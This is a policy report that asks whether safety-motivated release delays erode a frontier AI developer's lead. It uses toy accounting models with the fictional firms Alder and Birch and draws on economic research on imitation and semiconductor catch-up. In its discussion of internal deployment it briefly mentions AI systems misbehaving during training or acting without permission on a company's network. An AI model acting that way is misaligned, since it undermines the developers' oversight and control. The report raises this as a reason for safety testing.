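# Do safety-motivated release delays erode a leader's technological lead?

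## What counts as a lead, and what does a release delay hold up?

A *release delay* is the time a developer keeps a finished AI model from general release for safety reasons, for example while its own staff and outside testers look for ways the model could cause harm. Rivals keep working during that time, and people in the industry and in government disagree about how much the delay helps those rivals.

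Some think that waiting hands the lead to rivals. Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that President Trump postponed an executive order on contact between AI developers and the government before a release in May 2026, because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Others expect a delay of a few weeks to make little difference. Still others think that waiting can protect a lead, because rivals can use a released model in their own research and copy from it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that generally favours releasing models sooner, calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

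This report concerns *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Researchers compare them on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. A *safety evaluation* tests what harm a model could do, or tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's guidance on frontier AI recommends using such tests to inform decisions about training and security as well as release.

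### The life of a frontier model

Training comes first. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. Later steps include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. During training, only the developer's own staff can see the model, and often only some of them.

The end of training is blurrier than the phrase suggests. Developers save snapshots of a model along the way, try them out, and go back to train some more. So a "finished" model, for the purpose of measuring a delay, is best understood as one that the developer could release if it had no safety concern. (A developer may also need time to set prices or find enough computing power to serve customers. That time is not part of a release delay, though from outside it looks the same.)

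The next stage is *internal deployment*, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. Engineers have it write code, and researchers have it run experiments, including some on how to build better AI. Access varies within a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Apollo Research, which studies and tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, points out that an internal model may have weaker safeguards than a public one and wider permissions, such as permission to change the company's code or run commands on its machines.

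This stage can last weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which the company's staff could use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. During those six weeks, rivals could not try the model and may not have known it existed.

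Outside evaluation often overlaps with internal deployment. The developer gives a few testers access under an agreement, and they report their findings. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Governments also test models. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their new models before full public release, California Insider reported.

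Evaluators may see a great deal that rivals never do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reviewed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR look at internal evidence but kept the right to redact confidential parts of the published text. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

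The *testing period* is the time that the developer or outsiders spend evaluating the model. It can be shorter than the release delay, because the developer may need more time to fix the problems that testing reveals. Evaluations can also take place outside this period. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the rules that leading developers have set for themselves, found that these rules typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

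Some developers then do a *limited release*, giving only selected customers or partners access. The usual reason is that a model good at finding security flaws helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them, and the developer wants the fixers to have it first. Outsiders may not know who has access. OpenAI, for example, declined to name the organisations that would get early access to its Astra model (Fortune, 2026). A limited release can also apply to part of a model. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available soon while opening its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

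*General release* means access for anyone who signs up or pays, including competitors. Their staff can then run the model on benchmarks, give it difficult tasks, and perhaps train their own models on its answers (*distillation*). If the developer also releases the weights, competitors can copy the model itself, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A release delay does not hold up work on the next model. That work can begin before the current model is released, and the developer can use the current model for it from the first day of internal deployment. By the time the public gets a model, its developer may have a better one in-house. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the Anthropic models available to most employees with those available to the public on each day from late February to late September 2026, and found that the internal models were ahead on average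 over that period.

### Capability lead and release lead

Because of that gap, there are two ways to judge who is ahead. The *leader* is the developer that has a given capability first, and a *follower* is any developer that reaches it later. The *capability lead* is the time from when the leader has the capability in-house to when the follower does. The *release lead* is the time from the leader's general release of the capability to the follower's release of a matching one.

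Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. On 1 March Alder has a model in-house that can do a week of a programmer's work unaided. Birch has an equally good one on 1 June, so Alder's capability lead is three months. Alder spends four months on tests and safeguards and releases its model on 1 July. Birch spends two weeks and releases on 15 June, so Alder's release lead is *minus* two weeks. Customers, journalists and ministers can see only the release dates, so they would reasonably conclude that Birch got there first.

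The two leads are tied together by simple arithmetic. If a developer's "wait" is the time from having a capability in-house to releasing it generally, then

release lead = capability lead + follower's wait − leader's wait

which for Alder comes to 3 + ½ − 4 = −½ months. Every extra week that Alder waits takes a week off its release lead, and every week that Birch waits gives one back. This is only bookkeeping, though. It takes Birch's date of 1 June as given, and whether that date would have been earlier had Alder released sooner (because Birch could have studied Alder's model) is a large part of what people disagree about.

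Release leads are much easier to measure than capability leads, since release dates are public. Measuring a capability lead requires deciding when a company "has" a capability, which could be when the first good snapshot comes out of training, when a small team starts to use it, or when everybody can. Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's internal models, which dates each model by when most employees could use it. Counting from an earlier date would make the same company look further ahead.

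Measuring a lead also requires deciding what counts as a match. A follower may equal the leader at programming but trail it at finding security flaws, so the length of the lead depends on the capability. It is therefore safer to measure a lead by capability than by product. If everyone can buy a model but only chosen testers can use its strongest hacking abilities, the developer has released the rest of the model but is still holding those abilities back.

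A developer's lead may be over another company or over another country's developers, and a delay can affect the two differently. *Trump postpones AI executive order cites need to compete with China*, in The Standard, reports that the order would have set up a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before a release. Trump's worry was the lead over China: "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was thinking of companies as well when he called a six-week delay "very substantial". He reasoned that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If one American company delays and another is close behind and does not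 wait, the first could lose its place while the American lead over China stays the same.

Amodei also uses "lead" in a commercial sense, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A lead in customers and revenue depends more on what a company has released than on what it has in-house, but it differs from a release lead because customers may stay with a supplier whose model is a little behind.

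### Three kinds of delay

"Delay" is just as ambiguous. A developer that wants more time for safety can hold back only the general release, restrict internal deployment as well, or go further and stop training. Each option interrupts different work, so how much a delay erodes the developer's lead depends on which one it chooses.

Holding back general release keeps a model from the public while the developer's staff go on using it. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay holds up sales of the new model but not necessarily research, and the model can help build its successor in the meantime. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment* prefers that a developer not delay the public version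 unless it also slows internal deployment and development.

Safety can also be a reason to delay training or internal use, not just release. Testing before release "does nothing to catch AI systems misbehaving during training or while being used internally", according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Keeping a model from customers does little to stop it from acting without permission on the company's own network.

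Restrictions on internal deployment can ban one use of a model or nearly all of them. Anthropic chose a narrow restriction. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using the model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei would like a law requiring every frontier developer to observe the same type of wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research and development, so every release delay would also delay the model's use in that work.

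Pausing training directly delays the next model. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, the six-week delay Amodei described. Neither company stopped all its work, and a developer that postpones one training run still has its researchers and computers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would simply spend the time on the later training steps of models it had already pretrained. How much a training delay sets a developer back therefore depends on what it does in the meantime.

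This also means that the three do not always occur together. A company can postpone a training run while its existing models stay on sale and in use by its researchers. The announced length of a delay is also, by itself, a poor guide to its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projected that the six-week pretraining delay would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. He projected that a 14-day wait before research use would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the developer repeated the wait for successive models. These forecasting-model outputs show how a shorter delay could have the larger effect, but they concern the date on which capabilities arrive rather than the distance between competitors.

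Some delays have no fixed length when they begin. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Anthropic's January date works partly like that, since Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A model may also fail the standard and never come out, as when OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The delay to that product never ends, but its capabilities are delayed only until the developer releases another model that has them.

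## When does a delay shorten a lead, and when does it not?

In the example of Alder and Birch, Birch had its model on 1 June whatever Alder did. But if Birch could have learned from an earlier release by Alder, the delay would have slowed Birch too.

A simple accounting model helps to keep track of this. It is an aid to thought, not a finding: it works out what follows from a few assumptions, and the numbers for Alder and Birch are invented. Start the clock on the day Alder finishes its model, and count in months. Alder releases the model after a delay of d months. Birch could carry on with its own research and reach the same capability at month I, its *independent arrival*. Or it could learn from Alder's model once that is out, for example by distillation. Copying takes m months from the release (the *imitation lag*), so it gets Birch there at month d + m. Birch arrives by whichever route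 is quicker. Writing "min" for the smaller of two numbers:

capability lead = min(I, d + m)

release lead = min(I − d, m)

The first line is Birch's arrival date, since Alder had the capability at month 0. The second line subtracts Alder's delay, assuming for now that Birch doesn't delay its own release.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same earliest-route logic to open-weight models that could help both attackers and defenders. In that analysis, a group gets a capability when it finds a substitute or can use the released model, whichever comes first. Withholding a model therefore delays only the groups that lack another route.

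### A distant follower and a close one

Suppose Birch is far behind. It would need nine months on its own (I = 9) but could copy a released model in five (m = 5).

| Alder's delay (months) | Birch arrives at month | Release lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A delay of up to four months doesn't shorten Alder's release lead. Birch's quickest route is to copy Alder's model, and it can't start until Alder releases, so each month Alder waits also delays Birch by a month. Over those four months, Alder's capability lead grows from five months to nine. If the delay is longer, Birch can release sooner by finishing its own model, so each further month shortens the release lead by a month. With a nine-month delay, both companies release on the same day, although Alder has had the capability for nine months.

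The general threshold is I − m. A delay is free, as far as the release lead goes, until d exceeds it.

Now move Birch much closer, so that it would finish its own model in two months (I = 2) and would still need five to copy Alder's. The threshold is 2 − 5 = −3, which means that no delay is free. Copying would only slow Birch down, so it arrives at month 2 whenever Alder releases. Without a delay Alder leads by two months, with a one-month delay by one, and with a three-month delay it comes out a month *behind*. Its capability lead is two months in every case. (As long as Alder's own research continues, a release delay can't shorten the capability lead in this accounting. It can only lengthen it or leave it alone.)

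This makes a visible lead an unreliable guide to how long a leader can delay without losing it. Suppose Alder releases immediately and Birch matches it five months later. Those dates alone don't show how much of its lead Alder would have kept if it had delayed by four months. If Birch was working independently, with I = 5 and a longer imitation lag, Alder would have been only one month ahead. But if Birch copied Alder, and would otherwise have needed nine months, Alder would have kept its full five-month lead.

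*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how a follower six months behind can need twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap (about 11 percent in the main example) by learning what the leader already knows. At the start, this learning supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly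 through its own slow research.

The twelve-month figure does not independently support the AI Futures Project's estimate, since Gan took it from that group and fitted the equations to it. Gan also shows how much the catch-up time depends on copying. If the follower is still six months behind but gets only 41 percent of its initial progress from the leader, it catches up in 7.6 months instead of twelve. A follower that copies nothing and has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than six because computing power keeps growing, so the follower covers the same ground with more of it than the leader had. These figures are for a leader that stops advancing altogether, which is a much stronger step than holding back a release. Still, they show that two followers with the same measured lag can take very different amounts of time to catch up.

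Alder has to choose its delay without knowing which sort of follower Birch is. Suppose it thinks that I is equally likely to be two months or nine, with m = 5. If it releases at once, its release lead will be two or five months, for an average of 3½. If it waits three months, the lead will be −1 or 5 months, for an average of two. The delay therefore shortens the expected lead by 1½ months, even though there is an even chance that it doesn't shorten the lead at all. Under this uncertainty, the expected loss grows gradually with the length of the delay instead of starting at a sharp threshold.

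### What if the follower tests too?

So far Birch has released its model the day it was ready. If it instead tests for t months, that adds t to Alder's release lead:

release lead = min(I − d, m) + t

When both companies test for the same length of time, t equals d and the formula reduces to min(I, d + m), so the release lead equals the capability lead. With the close follower, that lead is two months, whether both companies test for a week or for half a year. With the distant follower, equal testing lengthens the release lead. If each company tests for two months, Alder leads by seven months rather than five, because Birch starts copying two months later and then has to do its own tests.

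A leader with a close rival therefore risks losing its lead if it tests for longer than the rival does. If Alder has a two-month lead but tests for three months while Birch tests for one, they release on the same day. Holding every developer to the same requirement would prevent that, provided the requirement applies to the follower in practice. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law copied that condition and judged each model against the best existing one, Alder would have to wait, but Birch, arriving second with an equally good model, would not.

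### Do delays add up?

Developers release one model after another, so modest delays could add up to a large one. Whether they do depends on what each delay holds up.

Suppose Alder takes four months to build each model and then spends one month on safety testing. Birch also takes four months per model but is two months behind. It does no safety testing and doesn't copy Alder. The table compares a delay that postpones only Alder's release with one that also stops Alder from starting the next model.

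| Generation | Alder finishes (release-only delay) | Alder finishes (delay also blocks the next model) | Birch finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | month 0 | month 0 | month 2 |
| Second | month 4 | month 5 | month 6 |
| Third | month 8 | month 10 | month 10 |
| Fourth | month 12 | month 15 | month 14 |

With the release-only delay, Alder keeps its two-month capability lead throughout. It releases in months 1, 5, 9 and 13, always one month ahead of Birch. The delay pushes each of the four releases back by one month and does not accumulate.

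When each delay also postpones work on the next model, the delays add up. Three further generations now take Alder fifteen months instead of twelve. Its capability lead shrinks from two months to one, then to nothing, and by the fourth generation Birch is ahead.

Real delays often fall in between. For example, OpenAI paused only some portions of its work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If each delay of length d sets the next model back by a fraction b of that length, the leader loses n × b × d over n generations. At three generations a year, a 14-day wait before using each new model for research could set the leader back at most six weeks a year, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like to see in law could set it back at most six to nine months. Staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the actual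 losses should be well below these maximums, which assume that research stops completely.

The table also assumes that Birch keeps to its schedule when Alder slows down. A follower that depends largely on the leader's discoveries couldn't do that. In Gan's equations, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's *own* research never loses first place, although the gap may shrink. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Alder still moves at 80 percent of full speed with its blocking delay, so against a follower like Gan's, its lead would shrink but it would stay in front.

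### What the accounting leaves out

The most obvious omission is money. While Alder waits, it earns nothing from the new model and doesn't learn how customers use it or where it fails. Revenue pays for computing power, so even a delay that doesn't interrupt the researchers' work could slow a later model. That would make b somewhat greater than zero for a delay that looks release-only. RAND has built an economic model of two competing economies that tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware to work out when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one.

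The formulas also assume that the model isn't leaked or stolen before release. If someone steals it, the imitation lag runs from the date of the theft, and a thief with the complete weights may need hardly any time. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as an example of a model spreading without its developer's consent. The risk of theft can favour delay if the developer uses the time to improve its security. Lotz reported that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks partly to secure its model weights. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities work while speeding up security work might even leave the United States with a larger lead over China at the superhuman level, because American companies can't currently keep a determined state out.

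Alder usually has several followers, and its place depends on whichever arrives first. With more rivals, the first arrival tends to come sooner. If three rivals each have an expected arrival of nine months, and their arrival times are independent with a constant chance of success each month, the expected wait for the first is three months. (Commey uses the same arithmetic to combine several routes to one capability.) A close rival can also undo the effect of Alder's delay on a distant one. Suppose Alder holds its model back for four months, but Birch arrives and releases its own at month 2. A third company, Cedar, with I = 9 and m = 5, can then copy Birch's model and arrive at month 7. Without Birch's release, Alder's delay would have kept Cedar waiting until month 9.

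The accounting also treats I as a fixed date, although Birch might work harder once it knows what Alder has. Secrecy delays that reaction. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a longer lag between having a capability and deploying it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

The most important omission may be AI's own contribution to AI research. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. If so, a lead of the same number of months represents a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. Gan's illustrative full-speed path from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field takes 18 months and covers the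 second half of the capability scale in only the last three. A two-month lead is therefore a much larger difference in ability near the end of that path than near the start.

Keeping a new model from researchers also slows progress more when AI is speeding up research. If AI does little of the work, researchers lose little by using an older model and b is close to zero, but b could approach one if AI does most of the work. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and it likewise expects this rule to have the largest effect where AI was speeding up progress the most. Releasing the model, however, helps rivals, because using it in their own research lets them independently reach the next generation sooner.

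Applying this to an actual delay requires evidence on four things. Evidence on I is the hardest to get, because once a leader has released its model, nobody can observe when the follower would have arrived without it. The imitation lag, m, is easier to study, especially in older industries where the dates of the original and the copy are on record. Measuring the delay, d, requires both the release date and the finishing date, but companies seldom publish the finishing date. The fourth is whether work on the next model continued during the delay, which determines whether a month of delay sets the leader back a month once or every time.

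## How fast do rivals copy new products in general?

Since about 1980, economists have tried to measure how quickly firms copy each other's products, mostly by questioning managers in American manufacturing. The estimates range from a few months to several years, but they aren't all measured from the same event. For a developer deciding whether to delay a release, the starting event matters as much as the number of months.

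### The cost and time of copying

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of what imitation costs. They gathered data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast, choosing firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much a copy would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, a copy cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long, counting from the start of each firm's own applied research to the launch of its product.

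Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent or more than 100 percent of the time the innovator had taken. About one copy in seven cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had built up know-how not disclosed in patents. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

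In a larger survey, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market (*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, 1987). The table shows how many industries had each median answer for new products.

| Type of product | Under 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years, or not in time |
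|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 40 | 17 |
| Major, unpatented | 3 | 22 | 89 | 12 | 3 |
| Typical, patented | 5 | 39 | 72 | 6 | 7 |
| Typical, unpatented | 18 | 67 | 39 | 4 | 1 |

In two-thirds of the industries, a rival could copy a typical unpatented product within a year, while copying a major one usually took one to three years. These figures reflect managers' opinions about their industries, not records of actual copies, and managers in the same industry often disagreed.

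Most survey respondents also thought that only a few firms, typically three to five, could duplicate a major new product at all. Levin and colleagues point to earlier evidence that firms in some industries can develop products faster by spending more, so a rich and determined follower may well need less than the typical time.

### Has copying become faster?

Rivals came to copy new products much faster over the twentieth century, at least by one long-run measure. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long it took competitors to begin entering the market after the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge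 and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage, and some of it to the growth of markets.

The interval includes any time when potential rivals could have copied the product but saw no reason to, so some of the fall could reflect greater interest in copying rather than faster copying.

Later measurements are patchier. A 2003 study by Vakratsas and colleagues found that followers entered newer product categories sooner than older ones, though pioneers kept part of their advantage. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used citations to track how ideas spread. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation can come long after a rival has understood and used an idea, so these lags probably overstate how long copying takes.

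### When does the imitator's clock start?

Agarwal and Gort measure from when the original goes on sale. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measure from when the imitator begins its own research, which might be on launch day, a year later, or well before. A release delay postpones the imitator's start only if the imitator is waiting for the release.

Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms to study how soon rivals learn about new technology. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. So if a product takes more than 18 months to develop, rivals will usually know that it is coming before it is finished. Delaying the release can't undo that, but it can postpone whatever rivals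 would learn by examining the product.

Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate ways of learning about a competitor's new product on a scale from 1 to 7. Independent research scored highest, at 5.0, followed by reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works) at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the innovator's researchers, reading publications and studying patents all scored about 4, and conversations with the innovator's employees scored 3.6. Only reverse engineering clearly requires the rival to get hold of the product. When the managers rated ways of learning about new manufacturing *processes*, which a firm doesn't normally sell, reverse engineering dropped to 4.1 and most of the other scores barely changed. This suggests that withholding a product denies rivals one good way of learning about it but leaves them several others.

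A release may also persuade rivals that the product is worth copying. Scherer (2015) notes that imitators need time to recognise an innovation's advantages, and then perhaps even more time for their own development work. Enthusiastic customers could help rivals recognise those advantages sooner. An announcement could do the same before the product is released, if rivals believed it.

It matters a great deal when the copying time starts, as the example of Alder and Birch shows. Suppose Alder spends 20 months developing its model and finishes at month 0. Birch can copy it in 70 percent of that time, or 14 months, and releases its own model as soon as it is ready.

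| When Birch starts | Birch is ready if Alder releases at once | Birch is ready if Alder waits four months | Alder's release lead, without and with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after Alder, working independently for 20 months | month 3 | month 3 | 3 months, then −1 |
| When news of Alder's project leaks, 12 months into it | month 6 | month 6 | 6 months, then 2 |
| When Alder releases | month 14 | month 18 | 14 months, then 14 |

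If Birch starts from the leak, its arrival date doesn't depend on Alder's release, so the four-month delay shortens Alder's release lead by four months, just as it would against an independent rival. The middle row favors Birch, since knowing a product is coming helps less than having one to study. A real follower might also start from a leak and then use the released product to finish sooner. In that case the delay would slow only the last part of its work.

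### How firms protect a lead

The same surveys asked firms how they keep the benefits of an innovation to themselves. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing research laboratories that repeated much of the Levin survey. The Levin survey used a 1-to-7 scale of effectiveness, while the 1994 survey asked what percentage of recent innovations each method had effectively protected, so the two sets of scores can be compared only by rank.

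| Method | Levin: products (1–7) | Levin: processes (1–7) | Cohen: products (%) | Cohen: processes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53 | 38 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51 | 51 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35 | 23 |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43 | 31 |

Lead time scores higher than patents in every column. Drugs are the main exception, because a patent on a molecule is unusually hard to get around. In other industries, rivals can often invent a legal alternative.

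Secrecy ranked much higher as a way to protect products in the 1994 survey than in the Levin survey of 1983. Among the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could compare, it ranked first or second in none in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. Cohen and colleagues don't know why, but they give reasons for thinking that the different wording of the surveys didn't cause the change.

Cohen and colleagues describe firms that rely on secrecy before a product goes on sale and on patents, marketing and lead time afterwards. An AI developer that holds back a finished model extends the secret phase and, if a rival is close, shortens its time alone on the market. Until release, the model is like a new manufacturing process, since the developer uses it in-house and nobody else can buy it. Secrecy was the highest-ranked protection for processes in 1994, but Mansfield found that the details of new processes also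 leaked within about a year.

### Does being first last?

If a delay does keep a developer from being first to market, the harm depends on how long the benefits of being first would have lasted. In 1988 Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery argued that these benefits come from better technology, early control of scarce assets, or the difficulty customers would have in switching to a rival. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

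Going first also has drawbacks. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) explain in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* that followers can benefit from the pioneer's research and from the money it spent teaching customers what the product is for, and can wait until it is clear which design works. A pioneer may also be slow to replace its own product. Lieberman and Montgomery add that a pioneer is easy to leapfrog when products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which is better, which sounds a lot like frontier AI.

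Pioneers tend to get a larger share of the market. In money market mutual funds, which are easy to copy, first movers averaged 29 percent of the market, second movers 19 percent and third movers 6 percent. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that a longer lead gave the pioneer a larger share advantage. Second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate that advantage. The study covered only brands that had survived.

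Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis thought that this sort of omission had made pioneers look much more successful than they were. Earlier research drew on a few established databases, left out failed brands and relied on a single informant for each firm's history. A database that goes back only to the first *successful* firm will list that firm as the pioneer and omit the true pioneer, which failed. In 1993 Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed. According to Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), the pioneers led the market in only 4 of the 50 categories. The firms that Golder and Tellis call early market leaders did much better, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

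The comparison with early leaders is a little unfair, because a firm has to succeed to count as a leader. The definition of a market also matters. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a latecomer to copiers, when it was the pioneer of *plain-paper* copiers. And a review by Kalyanaram, Urban and a co-author found preliminary evidence that pioneers don't tend to fail more often than later entrants. So it is unsettled whether pioneers are especially likely to fail, but it is fairly clear that they can lose their lead and that later entrants can succeed.

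In a later article for MarketingProfs, after extending their work to 66 markets, Tellis and Golder warned that focusing entirely on being first often leads companies to release incomplete and flawed products. This gives some support to delaying a release to fix a model. But the markets they studied evolved over decades, so the fact that a firm could arrive 13 years late and still catch up is weak evidence about a race in which each product may help to build the next.

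### From factories to software

None of the surveys covers software. Levin and colleagues sampled only firms with publicly traded securities, so their sample includes few start-ups, and Cohen and colleagues sampled manufacturers' laboratories. The industries closest to software in the 1994 survey are computers and communications equipment. Lead time was the highest-ranked protection for new products in both, covering 61 percent of them in computers and 66 percent in communications equipment.

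Copying software should take less time than the manufacturing figures suggest, because the imitator doesn't need a factory. Mansfield's imitation costs included pilot plants, equipment and manufacturing start-up, which have no direct equivalent in software. But a frontier AI developer needs an enormous amount of computing power, and a follower without it could wait a long time to get it.

Reverse engineering is also different. A rival can start on the day of general release, but unless the developer releases the weights, the rival can study only the model's answers, whereas it could take a machine tool apart.

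For these reasons, the surveys' rankings probably apply to AI better than their time estimates do. For instance, the ranking of lead time above patents doesn't depend on having a factory. But if copying a frontier model took one to three years, as it did for a major unpatented product in most of Levin's industries, copying would be useless to a rival only a few months behind. A release delay could slow such a rival only if copying took weeks or a few months.

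## What do semiconductors show about delay and catch-up?

Chips are a good test of how much a rival gains from seeing a finished product, because anyone can buy a phone, take out the processor and study it under an electron microscope. Even so, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has for years remained about five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader. The industry's history also includes a leader that fell years behind schedule and once released a product too soon.

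### What does a follower need to copy?

A modern processor contains billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) under many layers of wiring. To match one, a follower needs a design for what the transistors do and how they connect. It needs a manufacturing process, the long sequence of steps for building them in silicon, and the equipment to carry it out, especially the lithography machines that print the patterns with light. It also needs production experience, because a factory with the right process and equipment can still produce mostly faulty chips.

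A follower can be close behind in one part of the semiconductor industry and far behind in another. Chinese firms were about two years behind the leaders in designing logic chips, the kind that compute, according to *China's Semiconductor Strategy Produces Uneven Results, New Report Finds* (2024) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in manufacturing those chips, and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment were even further behind, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024).

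Huawei, which designs its own phone processors, has experienced this difference directly. In 2020 it was among the first customers for TSMC's newest process, alongside Apple. US export controls ended its access late that year, and in 2023 Huawei returned with processors that SMIC made on an older type of process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a more recent SMIC-made processor, the Kirin 9030, and found that it performed about as well as those in three-year-old Android flagships. They attributed this partly to Huawei's designs and partly to SMIC's process.

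Their teardown also illustrates what a rival can learn from a finished chip. They cut thin slices through the Kirin and measured its transistors and wires to within a few billionths of a metre. They inferred from the spacing that SMIC had made its finest wiring with repeated patterning steps. But they could not tell from their slices of a TSMC chip, examined for comparison, which layers TSMC had printed with its most advanced lithography machines.

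A rival that buys a finished chip also learns little about the ones the factory threw away. Early in a memory chip's life, as much as 90 percent of the output can be faulty, and with experience the figure can fall below 10 percent, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). The rival doesn't get the thousands of small corrections that produced this improvement.

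### Learning by making

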